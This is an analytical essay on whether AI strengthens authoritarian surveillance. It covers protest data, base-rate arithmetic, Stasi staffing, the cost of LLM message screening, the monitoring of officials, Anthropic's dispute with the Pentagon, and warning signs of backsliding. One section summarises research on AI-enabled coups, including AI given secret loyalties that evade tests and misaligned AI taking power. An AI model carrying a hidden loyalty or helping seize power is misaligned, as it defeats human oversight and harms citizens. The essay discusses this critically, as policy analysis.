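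Recorded protest in China increased sharply after that. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor project counted 5,343 events in 2025, 44% more than in 2024. Carrozza and colleagues cite rising dissent as a reason to doubt how well digital control works. The count has since dropped. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 events in the second quarter of 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk reports 948 for the third quarter, down 33%.

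Neither the rise nor the fall is good evidence about surveillance. Freedom House links the recent fall to heavier censorship and warns that it may not reflect a real decline in protests. The project finds many protests through Chinese social media. When Freedom House checked 2,970 protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, two-thirds had been deleted. Tibetan Review quotes Kevin Slaten, who leads the research, as saying that the real number of protests is "much higher than what we capture".

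In the third quarter of 2026, workers led 44% of the protests and homeowners 27%. A slowing economy has left more companies unable to pay wages, so protest could have risen even if surveillance was becoming more effective. Protests by these groups usually target an employer, a developer or a local official, so although surveillance has not silenced people, the protests are not evidence that the party's hold on power is weakening. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that the central government can even benefit from reports of local unrest, because it learns from them where local officials are failing.

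Iran's rulers survived an uprising by killing protesters on a very large scale. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, in response to the women's protests that began in 2022. Many women continued to defy the code. In January 2026 millions of people demonstrated in all 31 provinces, the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. Security forces and foreign militias fired on the crowds, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

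The cameras did not prevent the uprising or make violence unnecessary. But they are a limited test of what AI can do, because they were mainly meant to enforce a dress code. They might have identified participants, but recognising faces is of little use for stopping a crowd of millions. By then, the outcome depended on whether armed men would obey orders to shoot. The contrast with Bangladesh suggests that a ruler facing a mass uprising depends more on loyal forces than on good information. Surveillance of officers might help keep those forces loyal, but none of these studies measures that effect.

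These cases also give a one-sided picture because they leave out the protests that surveillance prevented, which are not visible. Counting uprisings in heavily monitored countries can show that surveillance sometimes fails, but not how often.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such failures have a mathematical cause. Software that predicts who will oppose the government gives each person a risk score, and someone must choose the score at which the police act. Lowering this threshold helps the police catch more real opponents, but it also leads them to accuse more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and say that better AI cannot remove it.

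Real opponents are rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is a real opponent and a system is 99% accurate, meaning that it flags 99% of real opponents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a city of a million people:

- There are 100 real opponents, and the system flags 99 of them.
- There are 999,900 other people, and the system wrongly flags 9,999 of them.
- The police therefore have a list of 10,098 names, of whom about 1% are real opponents.

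The arithmetic is correct, and the same problem produced so many false alarms in the example of monitoring and backsliding. But Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of computing power can change the result, because it depends on the 1% error rate. If a system wrongly flagged only 1 innocent person in 10,000, about half the names on its list would be real opponents. Choosing the threshold would still involve a trade-off, but both kinds of error would be much smaller.

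The police could also run the list through a second system. If that system is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it would keep 98 of the 99 real opponents and only 100 of the 9,999 others, so about half of the remaining names would be real opponents. A third such check would raise that share to 99%, and the three checks together would miss only about 3% of real opponents.

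Real checks are unlikely to be independent. A journalist who often telephones activists will look suspicious to a program that analyses phone records, and again to one that analyses locations or social media contacts. The benefit of a second check falls quickly if it tends to make the same mistakes:

| Innocent people on the first list whom the second check also flags | Names left, per million people | Share who are real opponents |
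|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated mistakes) | 198 | 49% |
| 10% | 1,098 | 9% |
| 50% | 5,098 | 2% |

These figures assume that the second check correctly flags 99% of the real opponents on the list. Better AI would help more by using a different kind of evidence, such as the content of private messages, than by reanalysing the same records. The share of flagged people who are real opponents therefore depends partly on what the state can collect and has no fixed mathematical limit.

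Police also rarely need to search a whole population. If they start with people linked to a banned group, and 1 in 20 of these are organisers, then 84% of the people flagged by the same 99% accurate system will be organisers. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better for tracking known suspects than for finding unknown ones. Xu's evidence on arrests fits this, because the Golden Shield databases included lists of people the police already considered a threat.

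Rulers may also care less about false accusations than the argument assumes. If an accusation leads only to closer monitoring, they may accept a list of 10,000 mostly harmless people. Some rulers may even want innocent people to be afraid. Anastasopoulos and Lian recognise that people censor themselves when they think the state sees everything, whether or not it does.

Tolerating surveillance mistakes becomes dangerous for rulers when the police punish everyone who is flagged, because people who expect punishment whatever they do have less reason to stay loyal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. This may have worked that day, but it also showed the public that officials could manipulate a supposedly medical system.

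The health codes and the protests of November 2022 are only loose examples of the dilemma that Anastasopoulos and Lian use them to illustrate. The codes were supposed to classify people by their risk of infection, and the protests were largely a reaction to lockdowns. They show that errors and abuse in an automated system can anger people, but not that a system for identifying dissidents must fail.

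The article's other arguments are less mathematical and probably stronger. People change their behaviour once they know what the software detects, by using code words, wearing masks or leaving their phones at home. Local officials also distort the data, hiding unrest or exaggerating threats depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance. More accurate software does not by itself correct false reports, but a government may be harder to deceive if it can compare those reports with camera footage and messages it collects itself.

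### Elections

Frantz and colleagues found that elections tied with protests as the most common way for dictatorships to fall between 2001 and 2017, often because mass protests had forced or accompanied the vote. Yet the studies above provide almost no evidence on whether surveillance helps rulers win elections. China has no competitive national elections, so neither *AI-tocracy* nor Xu's study could examine this. Frantz and colleagues included election defeats in their measure of collapse but did not analyse them separately. The trade data cover how fairly governments ran elections, not whether they won.

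Surveillance might help rulers stay in power in at least two ways. Spying on an opposition campaign could reveal its plans or produce embarrassing material. Monitoring voters could let the government reward its supporters and punish its opponents, at least where it can discover or guess how people vote.

There is good evidence that the second method hurts people. In Venezuela, a program called Maisanta spread the 2004 list of petition signers throughout the bureaucracy. Xu cites research finding that people identified as opponents lost earnings and that their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. But this does not show that the punishment won votes, and the opposition won the 2015 legislative election.

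Whether spying on rivals helps governments stay in power is equally unclear. Poland's governing party won in 2019, when the security services used spyware against its main rival's campaign, and lost in 2023, when they had almost stopped using it. Hungary's government lost in 2026 even though it had allegedly spied on its main challenger. Without surveillance, the losing governments might have lost by more, and Poland's governing party might still have won in 2019.

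Researchers could test how surveillance affects voters where a government introduces a monitoring system in some districts before others, as China did with its cameras. If the ruling party's vote had followed the same trend in both groups of districts, then rose more in those that got the system first, surveillance would be a likely cause. Researchers would also need to check whether the government had started with districts it expected to win, and whether officials had counted the votes honestly.

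## What AI changes

States have long been able to collect more information than they could review, because people had to listen to recordings, open letters, write reports and file them where colleagues could find them. AI can now do much of that work. This could make surveillance more useful to rulers and its growth harder for outsiders to notice.

### The labour limit and the Stasi

Close surveillance used to take many people. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had fewer than 3,000 full-time employees in 1950 and about 91,000 in October 1989, in a country of 16.4 million. Informers reported to it on colleagues, neighbours and sometimes their own families. Its surviving files would fill about 111 kilometres of shelves.

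Published estimates of the Stasi's size range from one person for every 180 East Germans to one for every 6.5, mainly because they count different people. The lowest ratio counts only full-time staff and comes from the ministry's records. The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs put the number of informers in 1989 at about 189,000. Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, another historian, argued for about 109,000, leaving out groups such as people who only lent the Stasi a flat for secret meetings. The journalist John Koehler got the highest ratio by also counting occasional sources, for whom no reliable count exists.

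| Who counts | Approximate number | One for every |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 91,000 | 180 people |
| Staff and informers (Kowalczuk) | 200,000 | 82 people |
| Staff and informers (Müller-Enbergs) | 280,000 | 59 people |
| Staff, informers and occasional sources (Koehler) | 2.5 million | 6.5 people |

The two middle rows are probably the best guide to the labour involved, but they still overstate how many people were watching others. The full-time staff included an armed regiment of about 11,000, and many informers rarely reported anything.

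The Stasi knew its opponents well but could not save the government. In June 1989 it counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, and regarded about 60 people as the hard core. On 9 October around 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces did not fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. By then tens of thousands of East Germans had left through neighbouring countries. Soviet troops stayed in their barracks throughout. Better software would have given the Stasi fuller files, but would not have brought Soviet support or made officers willing to shoot. The Stasi may still have helped delay such a crisis for decades, so its failure in 1989 doesn't show that its information was worthless.

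### What it costs to read everything

Suppose ten million people each send 50 messages a day, and a state holds every message. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a short message might contain 30.

10 million people × 50 messages × 30 tokens = 15 billion tokens a day

At $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read 500 million messages a day, each 30 tokens long, for $1,500. An analyst who read 5,000 messages in an eight-hour day would spend less than six seconds on each, and the state would need 100,000 such analysts to read them all, more than the Stasi's full-time staff. At $50 a day each, the analysts would cost $5 million a day.

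In 2025, OpenAI charged $0.05 per million tokens read by its small model GPT-5 nano and $0.40 per million tokens written. Reading the messages would have cost $750 a day, and adding a five-token label to each would have cost another $1,000. Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model from Anthropic, cost $5 per million tokens read, or $75,000 a day. The model also needs instructions on what to look for. Sending a 300-token instruction with each message would raise GPT-5 nano's daily reading cost from $750 to $8,250, though a state could avoid most of that increase by sending messages in batches. Under any of these assumptions, the software costs far less than the analysts.

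The sum leaves out the harder parts of surveillance. The state must first get the messages. If the service is encrypted, the state has to compel the company to help, break into phones or push people onto a service it can read. Other personal data may be easier to obtain. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing from two American civil liberties groups, argues that federal agencies buy sensitive data from commercial brokers and that no statute stops them buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. It also argues that AI lets agencies use this data to track movements, monitor speech and profile individuals at scale.

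Checking the software's alerts for errors also takes work. If the software flags one message in a thousand, it produces 500,000 alerts a day, and checking them at five minutes each would take about 5,200 people. If it flags one in a hundred, checking would take 52,000. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe this as a trade-off over how much autonomy to give the system. Waiting for human checks cancels much of the gain in speed, but if officers act on alerts without checking them, even a small error rate leads to thousands of wrongful accusations.

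A government can clear a backlog of cases awaiting human checks by checking them badly. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used by police, armed forces and other authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The features they identify as enabling authoritarian practices include overseers not following the rules for oversight, which makes human oversight meaningless. The need for staff to check cases is therefore a weaker limit on a government that doesn't mind punishing the wrong people.

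A state must also act on what its surveillance finds. Arrests and interrogations still take officers, but a state that controls people's benefits, bank accounts or travel passes can punish them through a database. Venezuela's fatherland card and the red health codes in Henan show how this might work without advanced AI. Using AI to read surveillance data at scale would be most dangerous in a state that already has the data and can act on it automatically.

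### Monitoring officials

Rulers need information about their own officials as well as the public. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, calls civil servants a neglected source of democratic resilience. They can delay an abusive order, leak it or refuse to cooperate, because politicians cannot perfectly observe what officials want or do. Nagawa argues that AI is making officials easier to observe. States are collecting more data on their employees, and AI can combine records from separate systems, so illiberal leaders can find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. A leader who once had to guess who leaked a document could use software to compare records of who opened it, who printed it and who called a journalist.

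Even a small drop in each official's willingness to expose an illegal order could make the order much more likely to stay secret. Suppose the order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If fear of monitoring lowers each official's chance to 1%, the chance that the order stays secret rises to about 82%.

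But officials can adapt by not writing things down, meeting in person, or following every procedure so carefully that nothing gets done, which may be hard for software to distinguish from diligence. Leakers are also rare, so a system that looks for them will mostly flag loyal staff, and a leader who punishes everyone flagged will lose competent people. The unit that runs the monitoring also becomes a danger, since it can accuse anyone and conceal its own disloyalty. Dragu and Przeworski modelled this problem for security agents.

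Leaders also have older ways to get obedience. Trump dismissed inspectors general without the help of software, and Nagawa's argument is weakest where a leader can fire officials and appoint loyalists at will. It is stronger where the law protects officials' jobs and the leader needs a reason to remove them, because detailed records of anyone's work will usually contain some breach of the rules.

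Resistance by officials is not always good for democracy. Officials may obstruct an elected government's lawful programme or hide their own corruption, and a government has legitimate reasons to monitor who opens tax files or awards contracts. It can use the same access logs to catch bribery or to hunt for critics, so the existence of the logs is weak evidence of its intentions.

### Replacing the people rulers need

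AI might also let a ruler govern with fewer officials. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) discusses proposals to replace federal employees with AI under the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. It observes that a new president's sweeping orders often have no real effect until they change what public servants do. The large number of these employees slows a president down, even if none of them means to resist.

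Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, take this argument much further:

1. Seizing power or holding it illegally has always required many people to cooperate, among them soldiers, police and officials.
2. Because these people can refuse, they limit what a leader can do.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work.
4. A leader with such AI could therefore act without them, and the limit would disappear.

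AI might enable a coup in several ways. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey the head of state personally. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect. Or a small group could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan, hack and design weapons far faster than its opponents. Replacing officials and soldiers with AI could also help an elected leader who was gradually removing checks on their power without staging a coup.

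The example of the illegal order shows how monitoring and replacement might combine. Monitoring lowers each official's chance of exposing the order, and replacement reduces the number of officials. The figures below show the probability that nobody exposes the order.

| Officials needed | 5% chance each | 1% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% |

Real officials do not decide independently, because one refusal can encourage others. The three who remain might also be harder to control than the original 20. If they are the engineers who maintain the system, any one of them could stop the whole operation.

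A more basic objection is that the leader would have to trust the AI. A comment in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, to take power. The leader would rely on AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it in check. This gives a careful leader a reason not to try, but an overconfident one might try anyway.

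Physical force is another obstacle. Software can write orders and analyse intelligence, but the outcomes in Leipzig, Dhaka and Tehran depended on armed people, and no ruler has yet replaced an army with machines. The argument is therefore a forecast about AI and robots more capable than those governments have so far used to hold power. It applies sooner to desk work, such as choosing which citizens to investigate or whose benefits to stop.

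AI systems could also be built to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments build systems that will not assist a coup and check them for hidden loyalties. A system that reliably refused such orders could be a stronger barrier than frightened officials, provided that the leader could not alter or replace it.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) see two opposite dangers in a future where AI matches people at most kinds of work. Automating the judgements that officials now make could help create a despotic state with far greater powers of surveillance and control. But private groups with the same technology could become so capable that the state loses its legitimacy and authority. In that case, a government might expand surveillance because it was weakening, and an observer could mistake this for entrenchment.

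### Which governments gain most

Carrozza and colleagues argue that AI helps governments still building control more than it helps established autocracies. They base this view on China, which spent decades adding digital tools to a network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations that already reached into everyday life. Governments without such a network can now use AI as a shortcut, while China's government gains less because it could already watch people closely.

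The Stasi's growth supports the first half of this argument. The agency took almost 40 years to reach its full size, and few elected leaders stay in power that long. The second half is less certain. If AI works best alongside informers and local police, the states that already have them should gain the most. A camera alert is of little use without an officer nearby to respond, and the best evidence that face recognition dampens unrest comes from China, where the police are numerous and well organised.

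Carrozza and colleagues base their judgement mainly on China and its neighbours. The trade data that Beraja and colleagues assembled are not enough to confirm or refute it, because most of their results pool autocracies with weak democracies. A direct test would compare countries that bought similar systems but began with police forces of different sizes. Until someone runs that test, Carrozza and colleagues' argument is more convincing for identifying people and reading their messages, where software can replace staff, than for acting on what the software finds.

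### Limits set by AI developers

Governments that rent AI from a company depend on its terms, and some developers prohibit certain kinds of surveillance. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned users, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, who had asked ChatGPT to help design social media monitoring tools. The most important test of these restrictions so far is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

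The department began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In January 2026 it asked for unrestricted use for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. These two uses correspond closely to the dangers above, watching the population and replacing soldiers. Anthropic's stated reason was that Claude was not ready for safe use in either, according to a summary in the court order reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, and the administration argued that a technology company should not control military operations.

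On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company over risks such as spying or sabotage. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. According to an appeals court order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, Anthropic's refusal prompted the decision.

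The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which have disagreed. A federal judge in California blocked the designation under one law in March and ruled in August that it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals court in Washington, D.C., which considered the designation under the other law, declined to suspend it in April. It upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one, finding that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

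*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department had nearly completed the move. The department had other suppliers. Contract records described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) also link the military with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic's refusal therefore caused the government a delay and some expense but did not deprive it of advanced AI.

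Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as "lawful". If all mass domestic surveillance were illegal, Anthropic's limit would forbid nothing that the department could lawfully do. ACLU and CDT argue that existing law has large gaps, especially for purchased data, and is weakly enforced. They say an agency could build detailed profiles of millions of Americans without breaking any statute. Even if the department doesn't want to do this, it may reasonably object to a private company deciding which lawful operations it can carry out, because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers.

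A limit that bars only illegal uses is weak protection against a backsliding government, because such governments change the law. Hungary's ministerial warrants and Poland's access to internet data were both legal under domestic law. A contractual ban would still apply after the law changed, but it would be effective only while the company was willing to enforce it and the government had no good substitute. Governments can also download models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They can then run the models on their own computers, where the developer cannot see how they are used or withdraw access.

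### Fewer traces and less time

A camera network needs poles, cables and usually a public tender, and a larger secret police needs recruits, offices and wages. But a better model for searching records the state already holds may need only a software update under an existing contract. Anyone who could see the Stasi's payroll could have tracked its growth by headcount. Headcount could mislead today, since Chinese police departments that bought face recognition went on to hire fewer officers.

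Even legislators may not notice software that scores people. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, says that members of parliament or Congress learned of two secret scoring systems only after leaks. One is Quiet Skies, an American programme that scored air travellers, and the other is SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The Dutch example is weaker than the paper suggests, because parliament had approved a legal basis for SyRI, though the public could not see how the system chose people.

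Responsibility for surveillance may also be too scattered for anyone to see the whole system. Sania and colleagues found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected these features to vary with the type of regime. They conclude that fragmented systems, in which several agencies and companies each run a part, can escape oversight because nobody is accountable for the whole. They could study only systems with enough public documentation, so the problem may be worse among undocumented ones.

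Large-scale analysis still leaves some traces because it needs computing power, access to data and often an outside supplier, any of which can produce a contract or a dispute. But these records do not always become public promptly. The Intercept had to sue for the documents behind Biddle's article. The dispute with Anthropic became public because the company refused and the department punished it. If the company had agreed, outsiders might have learned nothing about the terms.

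Slow disclosure matters more when governments can build monitoring systems quickly. Suppose a government takes two years to build one and moves against its opponents as soon as the system works. If outsiders learn of the project a year after it starts, they have a year's warning. If software cuts the work to six months and disclosure still takes a year, they find out six months after the government has acted. Other steps may not speed up, because software doesn't change judges' terms or election dates, and a government may still need a parliamentary majority before it can use the system. AI is therefore more likely to shorten the time between a decision to monitor and the system's first political use than the whole course of democratic decline.

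Statistics from earlier decades may also stop applying. In the invented example of 100 democracies, monitoring expanded in 4 of the 5 that declined and 30 of the 95 that did not, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. If cheap AI led 60 of the 95 to expand monitoring, the ratio would fall to about 1.3. It would also fall to about 1.3 if the number stayed at 30 but software updates hid the expansion in two of the four declining countries. If both happened, the ratio would be about 0.6, and visible expansion would be more common in the countries that did not decline.

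No study yet shows which way the real ratio is moving. Beraja, Frantz and their colleagues analysed data that end between 2017 and 2021, when governments could buy facial recognition software but still needed people to read most of what they collected.

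## Which signs could give early warning

Surveillance capacity grows in so many stable democracies that its growth alone is a weak warning sign. Narrower events, such as the six below, may be better signs. Outsiders could in principle tell when each one happened, so they would not have to wait for yearly scores.

| Sign | What to record | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of oversight | The day an agency stops needing independent approval to watch someone, or the day its reviewers can no longer act | Official gazettes, court judgments, dismissals |
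| Joined records | The day police, immigration or election officials can search for named people in tax, health or other records meant for another purpose | Privacy notices, data-sharing agreements, lawsuits |
| Confirmed spying | A finding by a court, official inquiry or forensic laboratory that the state spied on a journalist, judge or opposition politician, with the dates of the spying and the disclosure | Citizen Lab, Amnesty International, court files |
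| Purchases during unrest | A contract for tools that can watch a large population, signed in a year when unrest is at least one standard deviation above the country's average | The trade data of Beraja and colleagues, public tenders, GDELT |
| Face recognition at protests | Police use it to identify people for attending a peaceful protest, or a new law lets them | Police notices, court files, rights groups |
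| Loyalty monitoring | A public body uses AI to search officials' messages or contacts for political views or links to critics | Contracts, staff unions, employment tribunals, leaks |

Nobody has measured a likelihood ratio for any of these signs. The judgements below are based on a few well-documented cases and some cross-national data, and on reasoning where that evidence is lacking.

### Weaker oversight and joined records

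When an agency no longer needs independent approval for surveillance, nobody outside the government can refuse its requests. Hungary removed this requirement for one police force eight years before the first confirmed political spying there, and Poland weakened it three years before. In the United States, the first arrests of foreign students over their speech came only two months after the dismissal of inspectors general. Democracy was already declining in Hungary and Poland when oversight weakened, so the change was an early sign of political spying but not of democratic decline.

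Observers should record the loss of a safeguard rather than its absence, because many democracies never had one. British ministers, for example, approved interception without a judge for decades before the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The main false alarms are likely to come from security laws that parliaments pass after terrorist attacks.

Oversight can also fail while the law stays the same. Sania and colleagues found that systems run by executive authorities, particularly in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers detail how AI systems can enable authoritarianism* notes that information about oversight was especially scarce for the Chinese, Russian and Israeli systems in the study by Sania and colleagues. A government can appoint loyal members to the reviewing body, or bypass it in secret, as the American president did in 2001.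 The rate at which reviewers refuse requests offers a partial check. It is suspicious if refusals stop soon after new members arrive, although agencies may have stopped sending weak requests.

In the United States, the public notices that should show when agencies join records can come late. Agencies must publish a notice at least 30 days before putting a system of personal records to a new use. SAVE, the homeland security department's system for checking immigration status, is an example of a late notice. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), President Trump ordered wider citizenship checks on voters on 25 March 2025. The department agreed to link SAVE to Social Security records on 15 May and launched the expanded system a week later, but didn't publish the notice until 31 October. The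 president's order gave 58 days' warning of the launch, while the notice appeared 162 days after it.

The new system covered citizens born in the United States and let states search for many people at once. Some members of the groups that sued lost their voter registrations after the system wrongly identified them as non-citizens. The administration says that joining the records makes citizenship checks faster and more reliable, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ asks Supreme Court to unblock voter database* (2026).

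Ordinary administration is the main source of false alarms. Denmark has used personal numbers to link public registers since 1968 and remains one of the world's strongest democracies. Sania and colleagues found officials reusing administrative data for law enforcement or political punishment in both democracies and autocracies. Who gains access to the linked data is therefore more informative than the link itself. A link that helps a pensions office pay the right people is weaker evidence than one that opens tax records to the police.

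A government could buy software that searches separate databases at the same time instead of merging them. Each agency could then truthfully say that it still held its own records. Lawsuits may expose such arrangements, but slowly. The IRS shared addresses with ICE in the summer of 2025, and it was the following February before a judge found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, according to Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE ‘approximately 42,695 times’* (2026).

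### Confirmed spying and purchases during unrest

Confirmed spying on critics is the clearest of the six signs, but it usually comes late. The public learned of Hungary's spyware nine months before the 2022 election, which Orbán won, and of Poland's about 22 months before the government lost in 2023. By then, democracy had been declining in both countries for years.

The sign also appears in very different kinds of countries. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) includes examples of spyware abuse from Greece, Poland, Serbia, Armenia, El Salvador, Egypt and Sudan. It covers only countries where someone found abuse, so it cannot show how often spying comes before a decline.

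Mexico is hard to classify. In 2017 researchers reported that someone had used government spyware against journalists, lawyers and anti-corruption activists. Voters replaced the governing party the next year, so the spyware was a false alarm about that government. V-Dem later stopped classifying Mexico as a democracy, but by then a different party was in power. An observer can reduce such ambiguity by recording what happens in the six months after a disclosure. Britain, for instance, tightened its rules after the police searches for journalists' sources. It is a much stronger warning sign when a government protects those responsible and keeps the system running.

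Mexico also shows how governments hide purchases. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) surveyed 561 companies, investors and individuals in the spyware market and identified ten intermediaries that resold spyware in Mexico, some apparently using misleading contracts to conceal both the product and its maker, NSO Group. These sellers had been operating since at least 2011, and the evidence came mostly from leaks and from documents that later governments released. Company registers in Czechia and the United Kingdom give a company's full history, but those in Israel, India and Mexico give little or nothing.

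The evidence on surveillance purchases during unrest covers more countries than the evidence on any other sign. But Beraja and colleagues found that elections worsened only slightly after the purchases, and the decline may have begun before them. Many governments also buy cameras after riots, saying they want to prevent more riots. A government that knew observers were watching for this sign could buy in a quiet year, extend an old contract or let a city make the purchase.

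### Face recognition at protests and the monitoring of officials

Face recognition at protests is most informative as a warning sign when police use it to punish people for attending, rather than to find a suspect in a violent crime. The cameras and software may be the same in both cases. Hungary's March 2025 law on banned marches clearly served the first purpose. It came 15 years after the country's democratic decline began, but 13 months before the next national election.

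Privacy International's case studies of face recognition cover Brazil, Israel and the Palestinian territories, and the United Kingdom, so the technology's presence does not separate declining countries from stable ones. Police can also record a protest and run the search weeks later, out of public view. A ban on face coverings at protests might be a sign that police plan to identify people this way, but such bans can have other purposes. In EDRi's *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe* (2026), Privacy International says some governments have banned coverings at protests to make identification easier. West Germany, however, banned masks at demonstrations in 1985, long before police had usable face recognition.

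The earliest warning might come when a government starts monitoring its officials' loyalty, because a leader who plans to issue unlawful orders has reason to find out first who would expose them. This is an inference from Nagawa's argument about civil servants, and no dataset records when governments start such monitoring. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, by Snell, Mohamed and colleagues, describes a pilot index that uses 117 indicators to measure 27 countries' exposure to this kind of decline. The paper lists surveillance and loyalty screening among the threats not yet modeled.

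Observers would raise many false alarms if they counted every system that monitors staff, since most have legitimate uses. A government could buy such a system openly as a security tool. It could also frighten officials by hinting at software it did not have, leaving no purchase to discover. Dismissals and transfers are probably better evidence than contracts, particularly if an employment tribunal finds that managers searched messages for political opinions.

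The table compares the six signs. "E" marks judgements based on evidence, sometimes from only one or two countries, and "R" marks judgements based on reasoning.

| Sign | Likely lead time | Main source of false alarms | How a government could hide or game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of oversight | Two months to eight years before political use (E) | Security laws after attacks (E) | Bypass reviewers secretly (E) or appoint loyal ones (R) |
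| Joined records | Weeks to months before use, if observers follow orders and agreements (E) | Ordinary administration (E) | Publish notices late (E) or search databases without merging them (R) |
| Confirmed spying | 9 to 22 months before the next national election (E) | Abuses that the authorities then correct (E) | Buy through resellers with misleading contracts (E) |
| Purchases during unrest | Up to three years before slightly worse elections (E, weak) | Buying for public order (R) | Buy in quiet years or through a city (R) |
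| Face recognition at protests | About a year before a national election in Hungary (E) | Searches for criminal suspects (R) | Search recorded video later (R) |
| Loyalty monitoring | Unknown, perhaps before unlawful orders (R) | Routine security and anti-corruption checks (R) | Describe it as protection against data theft (R) |

All the lead times in the evidence run from a warning sign to political spying or an election, not to the start of a democratic decline, which has usually begun by then.

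### Growing capacity and weakening constraints

One proposal is to raise an alarm only when surveillance capacity grows while constraints on its use weaken. This makes sense because surveillance tools are more dangerous when no court can forbid their misuse. It should also prevent many false alarms, since stable democracies often buy these tools but less often disable the bodies that supervise them.

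The five country histories allow a rough check. The third column below gives the first date when outsiders could have seen both changes within about two years of each other. The fourth gives the date when constraints first visibly weakened, whether or not capacity had grown.

| Country | Decline begins | Capacity grows and constraints weaken | Constraints weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2010 | 2011 | 2010 |
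| Poland | 2015 | January 2016 | December 2015 |
| Venezuela | 1999 | 2004 | 1999 |
| United Kingdom | 2021 | No alarm | No alarm |
| United States | 2024 | December 2005 and March 2025 | December 2005 and January 2025 |

In Venezuela, an assembly controlled by Chávez's allies began dismissing judges in 1999. His majority enlarged the Supreme Court in 2004, the same year the list of petition signers was published.

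The rule does better than counting surveillance laws. It avoids 20 years of false alarms about Britain, because Britain's 2000 surveillance law came without a comparable loss of constraints. However, it misses Britain's later decline and still gives one false alarm about the United States, where the public learned in 2005 that the president had bypassed the court that approves wiretaps.

More seriously, the combined rule never gives an earlier warning than weakening constraints alone. Part of its accuracy also comes from counting an attack on the courts as a warning sign, though Haggard and Kaufman's definition already includes such attacks in backsliding. The rule is valuable only if governments that have weakened constraints and also expand monitoring go on to do more damage than those that have only weakened constraints, and five hand-picked countries are too few to establish whether they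 do.

Constraints are also hard to score while they are still being litigated. Between June and October 2026, three court rulings could each have led an observer to change the score. A judge struck down the expanded SAVE system in June. In September, the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the administration use it for the time being, as CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026) reports. In October, a federal judge ruled that the wider project of sending voters' data to the homeland security department was illegal, according to News From The States' *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026).

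Something similar happened with tax records. In February an appeals court declined to restrict the IRS's data-sharing agreement with ICE while the case continued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). In September the same court upheld a block on the procedure for carrying it out. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the tax code.

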